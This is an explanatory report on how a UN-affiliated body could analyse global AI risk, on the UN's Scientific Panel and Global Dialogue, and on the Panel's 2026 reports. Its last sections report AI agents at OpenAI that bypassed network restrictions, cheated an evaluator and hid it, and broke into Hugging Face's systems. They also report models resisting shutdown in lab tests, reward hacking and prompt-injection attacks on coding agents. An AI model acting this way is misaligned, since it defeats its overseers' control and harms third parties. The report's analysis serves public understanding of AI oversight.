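# Options for a UN-affiliated body to coordinate global AI risk analysis

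## What can an international body do without a world government?

A small number of companies in a few countries build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, while people almost everywhere use them. A government can regulate the companies on its own territory, but it has little say over a system that a foreign company trains and sells. Researchers and diplomats have therefore proposed an international body to analyse the risks of AI for many countries at once, often with some link to the United Nations (UN). A "UN-affiliated body" is any institution with such a link, through a resolution, treaty or agreement, and can range from a small expert panel to an independent agency.

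*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart et al., 2023), by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, made an early and influential case for working across borders. It argued that national regulation may fail to manage AI risks even inside a state's own borders, because its citizens can use foreign AI products and because accidents and misuse abroad can spill over. It also argued that a government expecting large geopolitical gains from AI has a motive to regulate its own companies lightly.

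A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes as the technology advances. In 2023, Ho and colleagues observed that the previous year's frontier models were already outdated and widely available. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Risk analysis means identifying possible harms, estimating their likelihood and severity, and stating how certain those estimates are. For a model that can help design chemicals, an analyst would ask who might misuse it, how much help it gives beyond a textbook, and how many people could be harmed, and would state how confident they are in each answer.

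Evidence for such answers comes from assessments and evaluations. An assessment is a structured expert review of existing research for policymakers. An evaluation directly tests what an AI system can do and how it behaves. A panel can carry out an assessment using only published papers, but an evaluation requires someone to grant access to the system.

### Sovereignty and consent

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory and laws, with no higher government above it. Article 2 of the United Nations Charter, the UN's 1945 founding treaty, makes the "sovereign equality" of members a basic principle. The article also bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction of any state", except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. How a government licenses, tests or taxes an AI company at home would ordinarily count as a domestic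 matter.

States take on most international duties by consent. A treaty binds only the states that join it, no matter how many do. An agreement is binding if it creates a legal duty for the states concerned and non-binding if it does not.

The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 members has one vote, can discuss almost anything but can mostly only make recommendations, so members seek broad agreement. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, the Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, meaning without a vote, because states are less likely to carry out a text they did not support. Any member can break consensus by asking for a vote, which gives every government a chance to hold out for softer wording.

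The Assembly has firmer powers over the UN's own affairs. Under the UN Charter, it approves the budget, divides the expenses among the members and may create whatever subsidiary bodies it considers necessary. A member that falls two full years behind on its dues can lose its vote. The Assembly can therefore create an expert panel on AI and make members share the cost, even if a minority objects, but it cannot order any state or company to give the panel documents.

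The Security Council is the exception to the rule of consent, because all UN members have agreed in advance to carry out its decisions. It has fifteen members and needs nine votes to act. Each of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto any decision that is not procedural. Before it uses its strongest powers, the Council must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then require UN members to cut economic relations or communications with a state, and as a last resort it may use force.

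The Council could in principle apply these powers to a dangerous AI programme, but the United States and China are both home to leading AI developers, and either could veto such action. A senior US official told the Council in September 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Klare, 2025, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*). States can also dispute whether an adopted resolution is binding. After the Council passed resolution 2728 in 2024, the United States called it "non-binding", while China maintained that Council resolutions are binding (*Binding or Not?*, 2024).

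### Legal forms of affiliation

States that want a UN-affiliated body can choose among several legal forms, which differ in how many governments must agree and in who pays.

The quickest option is a panel that the General Assembly creates by resolution. The Assembly set up the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation this way in December 1955, as it recalled in its resolution *Effects of atomic radiation* (2010), so the committee needs no treaty of its own. According to Japan's Ministry of the Environment, experts from 31 member countries review worldwide research on radiation exposure for the committee and periodically publish their conclusions, which governments use as scientific grounds for judging radiation risks. The Assembly also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by resolution, and appointed its 40 experts in February 2026.

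Existing agencies can also jointly host a new body. The UN Environment Programme and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) established the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) together in 1988. According to the IPCC's *Organization* page, the WMO hosts the panel's secretariat, and the General Assembly endorsed the arrangement that same year. A hosted body starts with an office, staff and member governments that already know each other, but it depends on hosts that have other work to do.

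A specialized agency is more independent. It has its own treaty, members and budget, and a formal agreement links it to the UN. One example is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which develops standards for air transport. Under the UN Charter, the UN may start negotiations among states to create a new agency. The UN's Economic and Social Council, a body of 54 elected members, then agrees the terms of the relationship with the agency, and the General Assembly approves them. The Assembly may examine the agency's administrative budget but can only make recommendations about it. An agency can also exist before it is linked to the UN. The United Nations' *UN Family of Organizations* page lists the International Labour Organization and the Universal Postal Union among agencies older than the UN. An AI body could likewise be created by a treaty among willing states and become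 affiliated with the UN later.

The last option is an autonomous treaty organisation that reports to the UN without being a specialized agency. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, has this status. The *Agreement Governing the Relationship between the United Nations and the IAEA* (1957) places the agency "under the aegis of the United Nations". The IAEA submits reports to UN organs and must notify the Security Council when a question within the Council's competence arises. Its inspectors' findings can therefore reach the only UN organ that can issue binding orders to states.

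How far an international body may intervene in national affairs depends on the functions that states assign to it, not just on whether a resolution or a treaty created it. For example, one treaty organisation may publish statistics while another sends inspectors.

### From assessment to enforcement

The present list of options for an AI body goes back largely to two works of 2023 that sorted institutions by function. Ho and colleagues identified eight functions. Four concern research and its spread: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and giving more countries access to it. The other four concern rules: setting standards, helping states to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as advanced chips. The group then bundled these functions into four possible institutions:

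- a Commission on Frontier AI, in which experts would establish a shared scientific position;
- an Advanced AI Governance Organization, which would set standards, help states apply them and perhaps monitor compliance;
- a Frontier AI Collaborative, a public-private partnership to develop or buy advanced AI and widen access to it;
- an AI Safety Project, which would give leading researchers the computing power and model access to study how to make AI safer.

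The paper compares its list with existing institutions. It names several forums that work on consensus, including the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development and the Group of Seven, but none that monitor compliance.

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI institutions and grouped them under seven models: scientific consensus-building, political consensus-building, coordination of policy, enforcement of standards or restrictions, emergency response, joint research, and distribution of benefits. Most of these overlap with the earlier scheme. For example, the proposed Commission falls under scientific consensus-building, and the Governance Organization under both coordination and enforcement. The main addition is emergency response. Maas and Villalobos found most proposals vague about the powers an institution would need.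 They also cautioned that states now often extend existing norms or adapt existing organisations instead of founding new ones, and that US policy has shifted towards non-binding agreements.

Joint research and the sharing of benefits do not require much common analysis of risk. The functions that deal most directly with risk can be ranked by how much states must give up for each.

| Function | What the body does | What states must provide |
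|---|---|---|
| Assess | Reviews research and reports what experts know and doubt | Money, qualified experts and freedom to publish |
| Convene | Brings governments together to compare policies and seek agreement | Attendance and some readiness to compromise |
| Set standards | Writes common rules or testing methods | Negotiators, and national laws that give the rules effect |
| Verify | Checks by inspection, measurement or records that states and companies keep their promises | Access to sites, equipment and records |
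| Enforce | Attaches a penalty to violations | Acceptance of penalties in advance, and other states willing to apply them |

Assessment requires the least from governments, but it is still difficult. Ho and colleagues pointed to a shortage of research on the risks of advanced AI and recommended clearly separating the experts from politicians with national interests to defend. They doubted that a commission with broad political representation could always reach consensus, and thought a nimbler, less official panel might sometimes work better. Broad membership is also disputed for a forum of governments. Critics cited by Maas and Villalobos expect very broad forums to be slow and to agree only on what every member will accept. Others reply that a forum without China would produce a fractured regime.

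International bodies negotiate standards slowly, which is a problem because frontier AI changes fast. Standards also do not bind companies until a national parliament or regulator turns them into rules.

Verification can be more or less intrusive. In the mildest version, states report on their own compliance, as Ho and colleagues illustrate with the Paris Agreement on climate change. ICAO and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, go further and monitor whether governments have adopted the rules. Such bodies sometimes also check whether governments enforce them. A still more intrusive option would be to place inspectors inside large data centres, which is partly analogous to nuclear inspections. Ho and colleagues expected agreement to become harder with each step.

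Without a world government, enforcement mostly means that some states withhold what others want. Ho and colleagues give the example of aviation, where states close their airspace to flights from jurisdictions without ICAO certification, and suggest that states could restrict AI imports in a similar way. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) proposes that an international agency certify national regimes for frontier AI, and that states without certification be unable to import advanced chips. Chip restrictions provide leverage as long as a few countries dominate the supply chain. They are less effective against older capabilities, however, because the computing cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years, by the estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. An embargo might slow a state's pursuit of the frontier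 but still leave it able to build the dangerous systems of a few years earlier.

### Why states might pay, and what money cannot buy

Governments might fail to fund even a modest shared assessment of AI risk. Suppose that an assessment costs 10 units and would give each of 20 states 2 units of benefit. If the states split the cost evenly, each pays 0.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead. But a state that paid for the whole assessment would lose 8, so no state would fund it alone.

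Six states could fund the project alone and still benefit. Each would pay about 1.67 and keep a gain of 0.33, while the other fourteen would gain the full 2 without paying. Economists call this free-riding, and every government would prefer to do it. If enough governments wait for others to pay, the assessment never appears, although all 20 would have been better off with it.

The General Assembly's power to divide expenses among members partly solves the funding problem by making contributions a legal obligation. A body funded by voluntary contributions, as the United Nations' own funds and programmes are, still has this problem. Compulsory dues also depend on governments paying them. The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law describes severe financial difficulties at the UN and names the United States as the leading defaulter.

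The arithmetic covers only money, but a good assessment of frontier AI also depends on information that companies keep as trade secrets and governments keep as military secrets. A state can pay its 0.5 on time and still refuse to share what it knows. Real states also don't gain equally. A state that leads in AI may value its lead more than any shared knowledge, and one that lags may suspect that talk of risk is a way to keep it behind.

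Rivalry between states matters most for verification. Ho and colleagues expected some states to stay out of high-stakes agreements for fear that others would cheat in secret or that inspectors would expose state secrets to an adversary. They thought technology could help somewhat, because automated monitoring might examine a large training run without revealing its contents, and because advanced AI requires so much computing that big projects are easier to spot. States would still have to negotiate the terms of access, and similar negotiations were fraught over chemical weapons and failed over biological weapons.

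## What has the UN already set up to assess AI?

The UN has created two bodies for AI so far, and both require little of states. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) assesses research. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) convenes governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly created both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325.

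### From an advisory report to a resolution

Both bodies began as proposals from a temporary expert group, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres convened in October 2023. According to the United Nations, its 39 members came from 33 countries and served in a personal capacity.

In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Seven rich countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries had joined none. The 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but none of the 29 in the group of Western states. The Advisory Body also found that existing initiatives were poorly coordinated and that compliance often depended on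 goodwill.

The group recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It raised the question of an international AI agency near the end of its report but did not propose one, preferring a "light, agile structure." The United Nations' press release on *Governing AI for Humanity* gives two reasons for light institutions: they could complement existing efforts, and they could adapt as AI changed. The choice also fits the problems the group had identified. A universal forum and a shared scientific report can help countries that have no say in AI governance. An agency with inspectors would mainly address a different problem, outsiders' inability to check what AI developers do.

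In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation, as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wider General Assembly resolution. The Compact turned the proposals for a panel and a dialogue into commitments, but states left the details for later. Its text, as reproduced in *Objective 5. Enhance international governance of artificial intelligence* from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN specialized agency, calls for "evidence-based impact, risk and opportunity assessments" by a panel with balanced geographic representation.

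Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on those details. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* timeline shows consultations from January 2025 and a first draft in March. States disagreed over how independent the Panel should be from governments, according to Tony Oweke in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke, now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US research institute, negotiated for a bloc of 134 developing countries. The bloc wanted governments to give the Panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. Both sides agreed more readily that the Panel needed protection from large technology companies.

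The UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution kept the core of the Advisory Body's first two proposals but scaled them back in several ways.

| Feature | Advisory Body's proposal, 2024 | Resolution 79/325, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific reports | An annual report, quarterly digests on AI for development, and extra reports on emerging issues | One annual summary report, with thematic briefs when the Panel sees a need |
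| Meetings of the dialogue | Twice a year | Once a year, for up to two days |
| AI incidents | Governments voluntarily share significant cases | Not among the listed topics |
| Staff support | A new AI office in the UN Secretariat | Existing UN bodies, within existing resources |

### How the Scientific Panel works

The Panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in their personal capacity. They do not represent their governments or employers, so a finding they support does not commit their home countries to anything.

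Under the resolution, the Secretary-General publishes an open call for candidates and recommends 40 members for the General Assembly to appoint. Candidates must have outstanding expertise in AI or a related field and disclose conflicts of interest. The list as a whole must balance regions and genders and include people from countries at different levels of technological development. Governments can nominate candidates, and the Secretary-General must give those nominations "due consideration" but need not accept them.

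No more than two members of the Panel may share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees cannot serve. The nationality limit means that the United States and China, which have the leading AI developers, can together fill at most four of the 40 seats. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, about 65 for each seat. The 19 women and 21 men selected come from all five of the UN's regional groups.

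The Assembly appointed the whole list for a term from 12 February 2026 to 11 February 2029. The United States, which considered the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, requested a recorded vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members cast no vote. Ukraine supported the Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour alongside Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

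The Panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. At its first meeting, on 3 March 2026, it chose Yoshua Bengio of Canada, a computer scientist who won the 2018 Turing Award, and Maria Ressa of the Philippines, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The Panel may also elect up to three vice-chairs, form working groups and consult outside experts informally.

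Each year the Panel must write a summary report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and present it at the Global Dialogue. The co-chairs also answer questions from the General Assembly up to twice a year. Because the members had less than five months before the first Global Dialogue, they published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. Bengio told the Assembly that the first full annual report would follow in 2027, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). Between annual reports the Panel may issue thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. It plans briefs on the environment, child safety and how well different governance instruments work, according to the Brookings Institution briefing *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026).

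The reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Panel could, for example, report how often chatbots give harmful advice to teenagers and whether age checks have reduced the harm where governments have tried them, but it could not tell governments to require age checks. In Geneva the co-chairs declined to recommend policies because, according to Tanner and colleagues, they thought this would politicise the Panel's evidence.

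The resolution contains few rules on how the Panel should reach its conclusions. Oweke attributes this to governments' failure to agree on a fuller set of principles. The members therefore had to decide how to select evidence, review drafts and handle disagreement. When the Assembly appointed them, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on and publish such procedures. The UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the Panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. The secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

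### What lies outside the Panel's mandate

The Panel's task is "synthesizing and analysing existing research", which is assessment rather than evaluation. It has no power to test AI models, demand data or inspect companies. The resolution provides no laboratory and does not require any state or company to answer the Panel's questions.

Suppose a company's internal tests show that an unreleased model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. If the company publishes the results, the Panel can weigh them against other research. If it keeps them secret, the Panel can ask about them informally, but the company can refuse to answer, and the Panel may never learn that the tests took place.

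This limits how far the Panel can act as the "early-warning system" that the UN's FAQ describes. The Panel can warn governments about dangers that researchers have already documented or that someone chooses to reveal, and it can do so fairly quickly because it needs no government's permission to issue a thematic brief. But it has no way to uncover a danger that only a developer knows about.

Military AI is also excluded, and negotiators widened this exclusion. The June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) excluded military AI only from the resolution itself. A July draft extended the exclusion to the activities of the Panel and the Global Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted that wording.

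In practice, the boundary is hard to draw. The same model might help a criminal break into a hospital's computers and help an army disable a power grid. The Panel can assess the criminal use, but the resolution gives no guidance on research that applies equally to both.

### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue is a meeting with no permanent membership and no power to adopt rules. The resolution lists seven topics for it, including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and open-source software. The organisers grouped these into four themes for the first session: the opportunities and wider implications of AI, gaps between countries, safety and compatible rules, and human rights and oversight.

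That session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, chaired by delegates from El Salvador and Estonia. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Global Dialogue, it had over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. Tanner and colleagues report that a White House adviser gave a speech, so the US government took part, though at a low level. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026) nevertheless describes the United States as absent.

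The organisers had asked for written submissions beforehand and received 1,532. According to Aneja and Gupta, more than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society groups sent more than any other type of contributor. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, data, skills and institutions they need to use and govern AI.

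The contributors chose to take part, so the ranking does not measure world opinion. A government that puts capacity-building first may also care a great deal about safety but need trained regulators before it can do much about it. Still, the ranking indicates what many governments want from the UN. China also asked the Panel's members to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the Assembly appointed them. A UN body that offered only warnings about frontier models would disappoint many of the governments whose support it needs.

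The session ended with a summary by the two co-chairs, which participants did not negotiate. In an extract that the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page reproduces, the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence" in four areas:

- AI holds great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Large gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
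- Governments and companies must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to cooperate.

None of the four points deals specifically with the safety of advanced models, although safety was one of the session's themes and the first priority of most non-governmental groups. They are also so broad that almost any government could accept them. For example, they would not settle whether developers should have to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

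Some participants made more specific promises, all of them voluntary. Guterres announced a pledge on child safety and a network for capacity-building, and an online hub displayed more than 350 commitments and initiatives from governments and organisations.

The Global Dialogue's second session will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with co-chairs from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. No later session has a date or place. The UN's FAQ describes the Global Dialogue as a recurring annual event. The resolution provides for yearly meetings but schedules only those in 2026 and 2027, and it lets the General Assembly reconsider the whole arrangement afterwards. Tanner and colleagues report that participants in a Brookings forum on AI cooperation concluded that the Global Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more.

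### Is the arrangement useful or powerless?

Supporters see the Panel and the Global Dialogue as complementary. A co-leader of the Geneva session on safety says in Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* that the Panel builds the evidence and the Global Dialogue translates it into direction for policymakers. All UN members receive the same assessment at the same time, which matters most to governments with few experts of their own and no AI safety institute (a government body that evaluates advanced models).

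A second argument concerns legitimacy. In *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, Oweke argues that the UN is the only platform where every country can help shape global governance. Many developing countries have struggled to change international tax and debt rules they consider unfair, and they hope to influence the rules for AI before those are settled.

Isabella Wilkinson made the opposing case in *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025), published by the London policy institute Chatham House three weeks after the resolution. Wilkinson judged the new bodies "mostly powerless" because of uncertain funding, rivalry between the United States and China, and a lack of enforcement powers. Wilkinson also doubted that they could keep pace with AI, or raise the alarm and broker cooperation in a sudden crisis.

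After the Geneva session, Aneja and Gupta criticised the Global Dialogue on similar grounds. They argued that researchers and civil society groups had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the Global Dialogue had no authority to turn talk into enforceable commitments. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for civil society groups, adds that the co-chairs' summary carries less political weight because governments did not negotiate it.

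The resolution supports the critics on enforcement. It imposes no duties on AI companies and does not require any government to change its laws. It also does not provide for emergency sessions, so a forum that meets for two days a year would be a poor place to manage a crisis. The criticism about speed is weaker for the Panel, which can publish briefs at any time.

The Panel must present its report at the Global Dialogue, but governments do not have to respond to it, explain why they reject a finding or report later on what they did about it. The supporters' claim that the Dialogue turns evidence into direction therefore goes further than the mandate. The mandate does guarantee that governments receive the evidence in public and that diplomats can question the co-chairs about it in the General Assembly.

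Most states never made enforcement a goal for the two bodies, so its absence doesn't mean they have failed at their task. Wilkinson also thought that they could set agendas and encourage new norms, and considered imperfect cooperation better than none. A later analysis, Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), concluded that the UN process cannot counter the technological dominance of the United States and China, but could help other countries link their existing initiatives and develop shared safety baselines.

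The resolution provides one way for discussion to lead to an agreement among governments. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must hold consultations in which governments try to agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for AI governance. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, which Oweke expects between October 2027 and August 2028. The General Assembly could use that review to renew the two bodies, let the Global Dialogue negotiate agreed texts, or start work on a treaty. It could also shut both bodies down, possibly before the Panel members' term ends in February 2029.

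## How sound and how independent is the UN panel's work?

The Scientific Panel has published two works so far. The Preliminary Report of 1 July 2026 surveys the opportunities and risks of AI as a whole. A thematic brief of 21 September examines one incident, in which AI agents at OpenAI broke into another company's systems.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote the Preliminary Report in about three months. Its members met in person for one three-day plenary and held more than 60 virtual meetings. They covered seven domains: AI science; uses in science, health, education and agriculture; the economy; security and the environment; human rights and democracy; culture, autonomy and child safety; and governance. They concentrated on the issues they considered most pressing and did not try to list every risk.

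### Main findings on risk

The central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, according to the report's web page.

Some harms are already widespread. The Panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures or videos. It also links several severe mental health incidents, including deaths, to sycophancy, chatbots' tendency to flatter and agree with users. Much of the evidence on the deaths comes from lawsuits that courts have yet to decide.

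For other risks, the Panel found some evidence but left important questions open.

| Risk | Evidence the Panel cites | What the Panel leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Attackers who hid instructions in documents and code tricked widely used coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | Whether defenders will adopt AI fast enough to offset its use by attackers |
| Biological weapons | AI is lowering the expertise that people need to develop and deploy bioengineered agents | How large the danger is, and when it could lead to a deliberate pandemic |
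| Persuasion | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and false claims worked as well as true ones | How effects on individuals add up to effects on society |
| Jobs | Employment of young US workers in exposed occupations fell by roughly 15% in relative terms, while Danish data show almost no effect | The overall effect on labour markets |
| Loss of control | In laboratory tests, AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown | How to keep agents controllable as they become more capable |

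The 84% and 51% figures are the highest that researchers observed, not averages. The kinds of evidence also differ. Employment records describe what happened to workers, whereas a laboratory test shows that a behaviour is possible but provides little evidence of how often it will occur elsewhere.

The Panel also treats the concentration of AI as a risk. Private companies developed 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters. Most governments therefore depend on systems they cannot build or inspect.

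### The evidence dilemma

Governments need evidence to make sound decisions about AI, but by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it. The Panel calls this the evidence dilemma and cites the International AI Safety Report for the idea. That report is a separate assessment, but its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the Panel.

For example, a government that waits for proof that AI helps terrorists make biological weapons may not get it until an attack happens. But if the government acts now, it may restrict useful medical research because of a danger that turns out to be small.

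The Panel gives several reasons why evidence arrives late:

- Developers know the most about their own systems, design most of the safety tests and choose much of what they share with governments.
- Models sometimes memorise the answers to public tests during training. They also score almost perfectly on a growing number of tests, which then no longer separate a capable model from a more capable one.
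- Models can sometimes recognise a test, and could hide dangerous abilities while it lasts.
- Agents work for long periods with tools and with other agents, and methods for testing them are immature.

The Panel considers the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable". It points to harder tests in realistic settings, methods for examining what happens inside a model, and monitoring after release. But realistic tests are expensive, outsiders can examine the inside of a closed model only if its developer gives them deeper access, and companies hold the data on how people use their products. The Panel cannot supply any of this itself, because its mandate covers only existing research.

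For example, the Panel's first report, on 1 July, described violations of safety instructions in laboratory settings. Far more serious activity at OpenAI had begun in May, but the public did not learn of OpenAI's role until 21 July, and the Panel examined the activity in September.

The Preliminary Report lists seven areas in which the Panel cannot yet draw confident conclusions: biological and chemical misuse, productivity, jobs, the environment, the global supply chain for AI, the effects of AI on individuals and society, and the effectiveness of governance. The Panel counted over 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company pledges, and found little evidence about how well they work. The Panel can therefore tell governments more about what might go wrong than about which policies would prevent it.

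### Likelihood, disagreement and review

As a risk analysis, the Preliminary Report handles likelihood and uncertainty well for productivity and poorly for catastrophic risks.

The Panel sets out competing forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and explains why they differ. Cautious estimates put AI's contribution at under 1% over ten years, while middle estimates expect total economic output to be 5% to 7% higher after the same period. A large survey of economists, AI researchers and forecasters gave a median of about 1.2% a year for the United States by 2030. The Panel adds that most of the disagreement in that survey was about how labour markets would absorb AI, and much less was about how fast AI would advance.

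The Panel's wording on the gravest risks is vaguer. It writes that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that the risk of losing control of agents "grows significantly" as they gain autonomy. It gives no probability, range or level of confidence for either statement, and has no scale defining words such as "may" and "likely". One government could read "may" as one chance in a hundred and another as one in three, and they could reasonably adopt very different policies as a result.

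The Panel may not be able to put a reliable number on the risk. Researchers have no past catastrophes of this kind to count, so any estimate would rest on judgement. But the Panel could say how strong the evidence is for each finding, or publish the range of its 40 members' estimates, much as the productivity survey did. That range would show governments how much the experts disagree, though it would not measure the risk itself.

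The Panel's task includes documenting scientific disagreement. The Preliminary Report does this where published studies conflict, such as those on jobs, and where experts dispute whether AI interfered with particular elections. It does not show where the members themselves disagreed. According to a disclaimer, the text represents "a broad consensus" and no member has to endorse every point. The report contains no minority statements and does not explain how the members settled disputes.

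Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden criticise this as a "smoothed" consensus in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026). They want the Panel to publish how it chooses topics, weighs evidence and decides what counts as agreement. They also point out that the Panel warns against relying on developers' tests of their own systems but bases many of its claims about capabilities on evidence from developers or groups close to them. Its discussion of AI and cybersecurity, for example, draws heavily on Anthropic's publications about the Mythos model. Few others had access to the model, so the Panel could hardly avoid such evidence, but it could have marked which claims outsiders had confirmed.

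The Preliminary Report discusses deepfakes, discrimination, surveillance, chatbots and neglected languages at length, so Tucker and colleagues are less convincing when they argue that the Panel emphasises catastrophic risk and treats the harms of existing systems much more thinly. They are right, though, that the Panel never explains how it ranked its topics, so readers cannot tell whether the emphasis on advanced AI reflects the evidence or the interests of prominent members.

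The Preliminary Report names no outside reviewers. It describes itself as a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", which suggests that this had not yet happened. But a UN press release quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN official who coordinates the Panel's secretariat, as saying that the report's contents were "independently verified". Independent experts wrote the report, but there is no sign that anyone else checked it before publication.

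Outside reviewers might have caught some errors in the executive summary. It says that automated laboratories increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. The main text says only that they produced more than ten times as much data, which need not lead to ten times as many useful materials. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. In the main text, the figure is roughly 60%, the baseline is 1940 and the claim applies only to the United States. These mistakes don't affect the main findings on risk. But the UN offers the summary in six languages and the full text only in English and French, so many readers can't easily spot them.

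### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, reported that an autonomous AI system had attacked its systems. The attacking system turned out to consist of OpenAI's models. Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call this the first publicly disclosed and verified case in which AI models compromised an uninvolved third party's systems from start to finish on their own.

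The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, examines how AI agents behaved during cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI. The agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's systems and those of a second company. No human directed the individual steps.

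OpenAI at first treated the incident mainly as a security problem. It later attributed the intrusion, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, to models that used misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that conflict with what people intended. The main model involved was a research model that OpenAI used only internally, so outside researchers could not have studied it beforehand.

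The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. In the Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that researchers had long warned about: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He says all three came together in a real system during the incident.

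The Panel's immediate lesson was that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. Its graver lesson was that today's training methods can produce agents that have goals of their own, knowingly break safety rules and hide what they do. An agent may learn to exploit flaws in how developers score its work (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). More capable agents could be better at both.

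The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The brief records that some experts consider human extinction plausible while others think it highly unlikely, and that "no reliable estimate" of the likelihood exists. It is clearer on this point than the Preliminary Report because it includes both the disagreement and the lack of an estimate. The Panel also warned against treating the lack of an estimate as evidence that AI systems will stay under control.

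Parts of the press release are worded less carefully. It says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", a sweeping conclusion to draw mainly from an incident at one company. There is better support for the Panel's narrower finding that OpenAI's success in stopping these agents does not show that people will be able to stop more capable ones.

The sequence of events shows how quickly the Panel could respond.

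| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July | An autonomous AI system attacks Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its own models carried out the attack |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two independent research firms publish technical reports |
| 21 September | The Panel publishes its brief |

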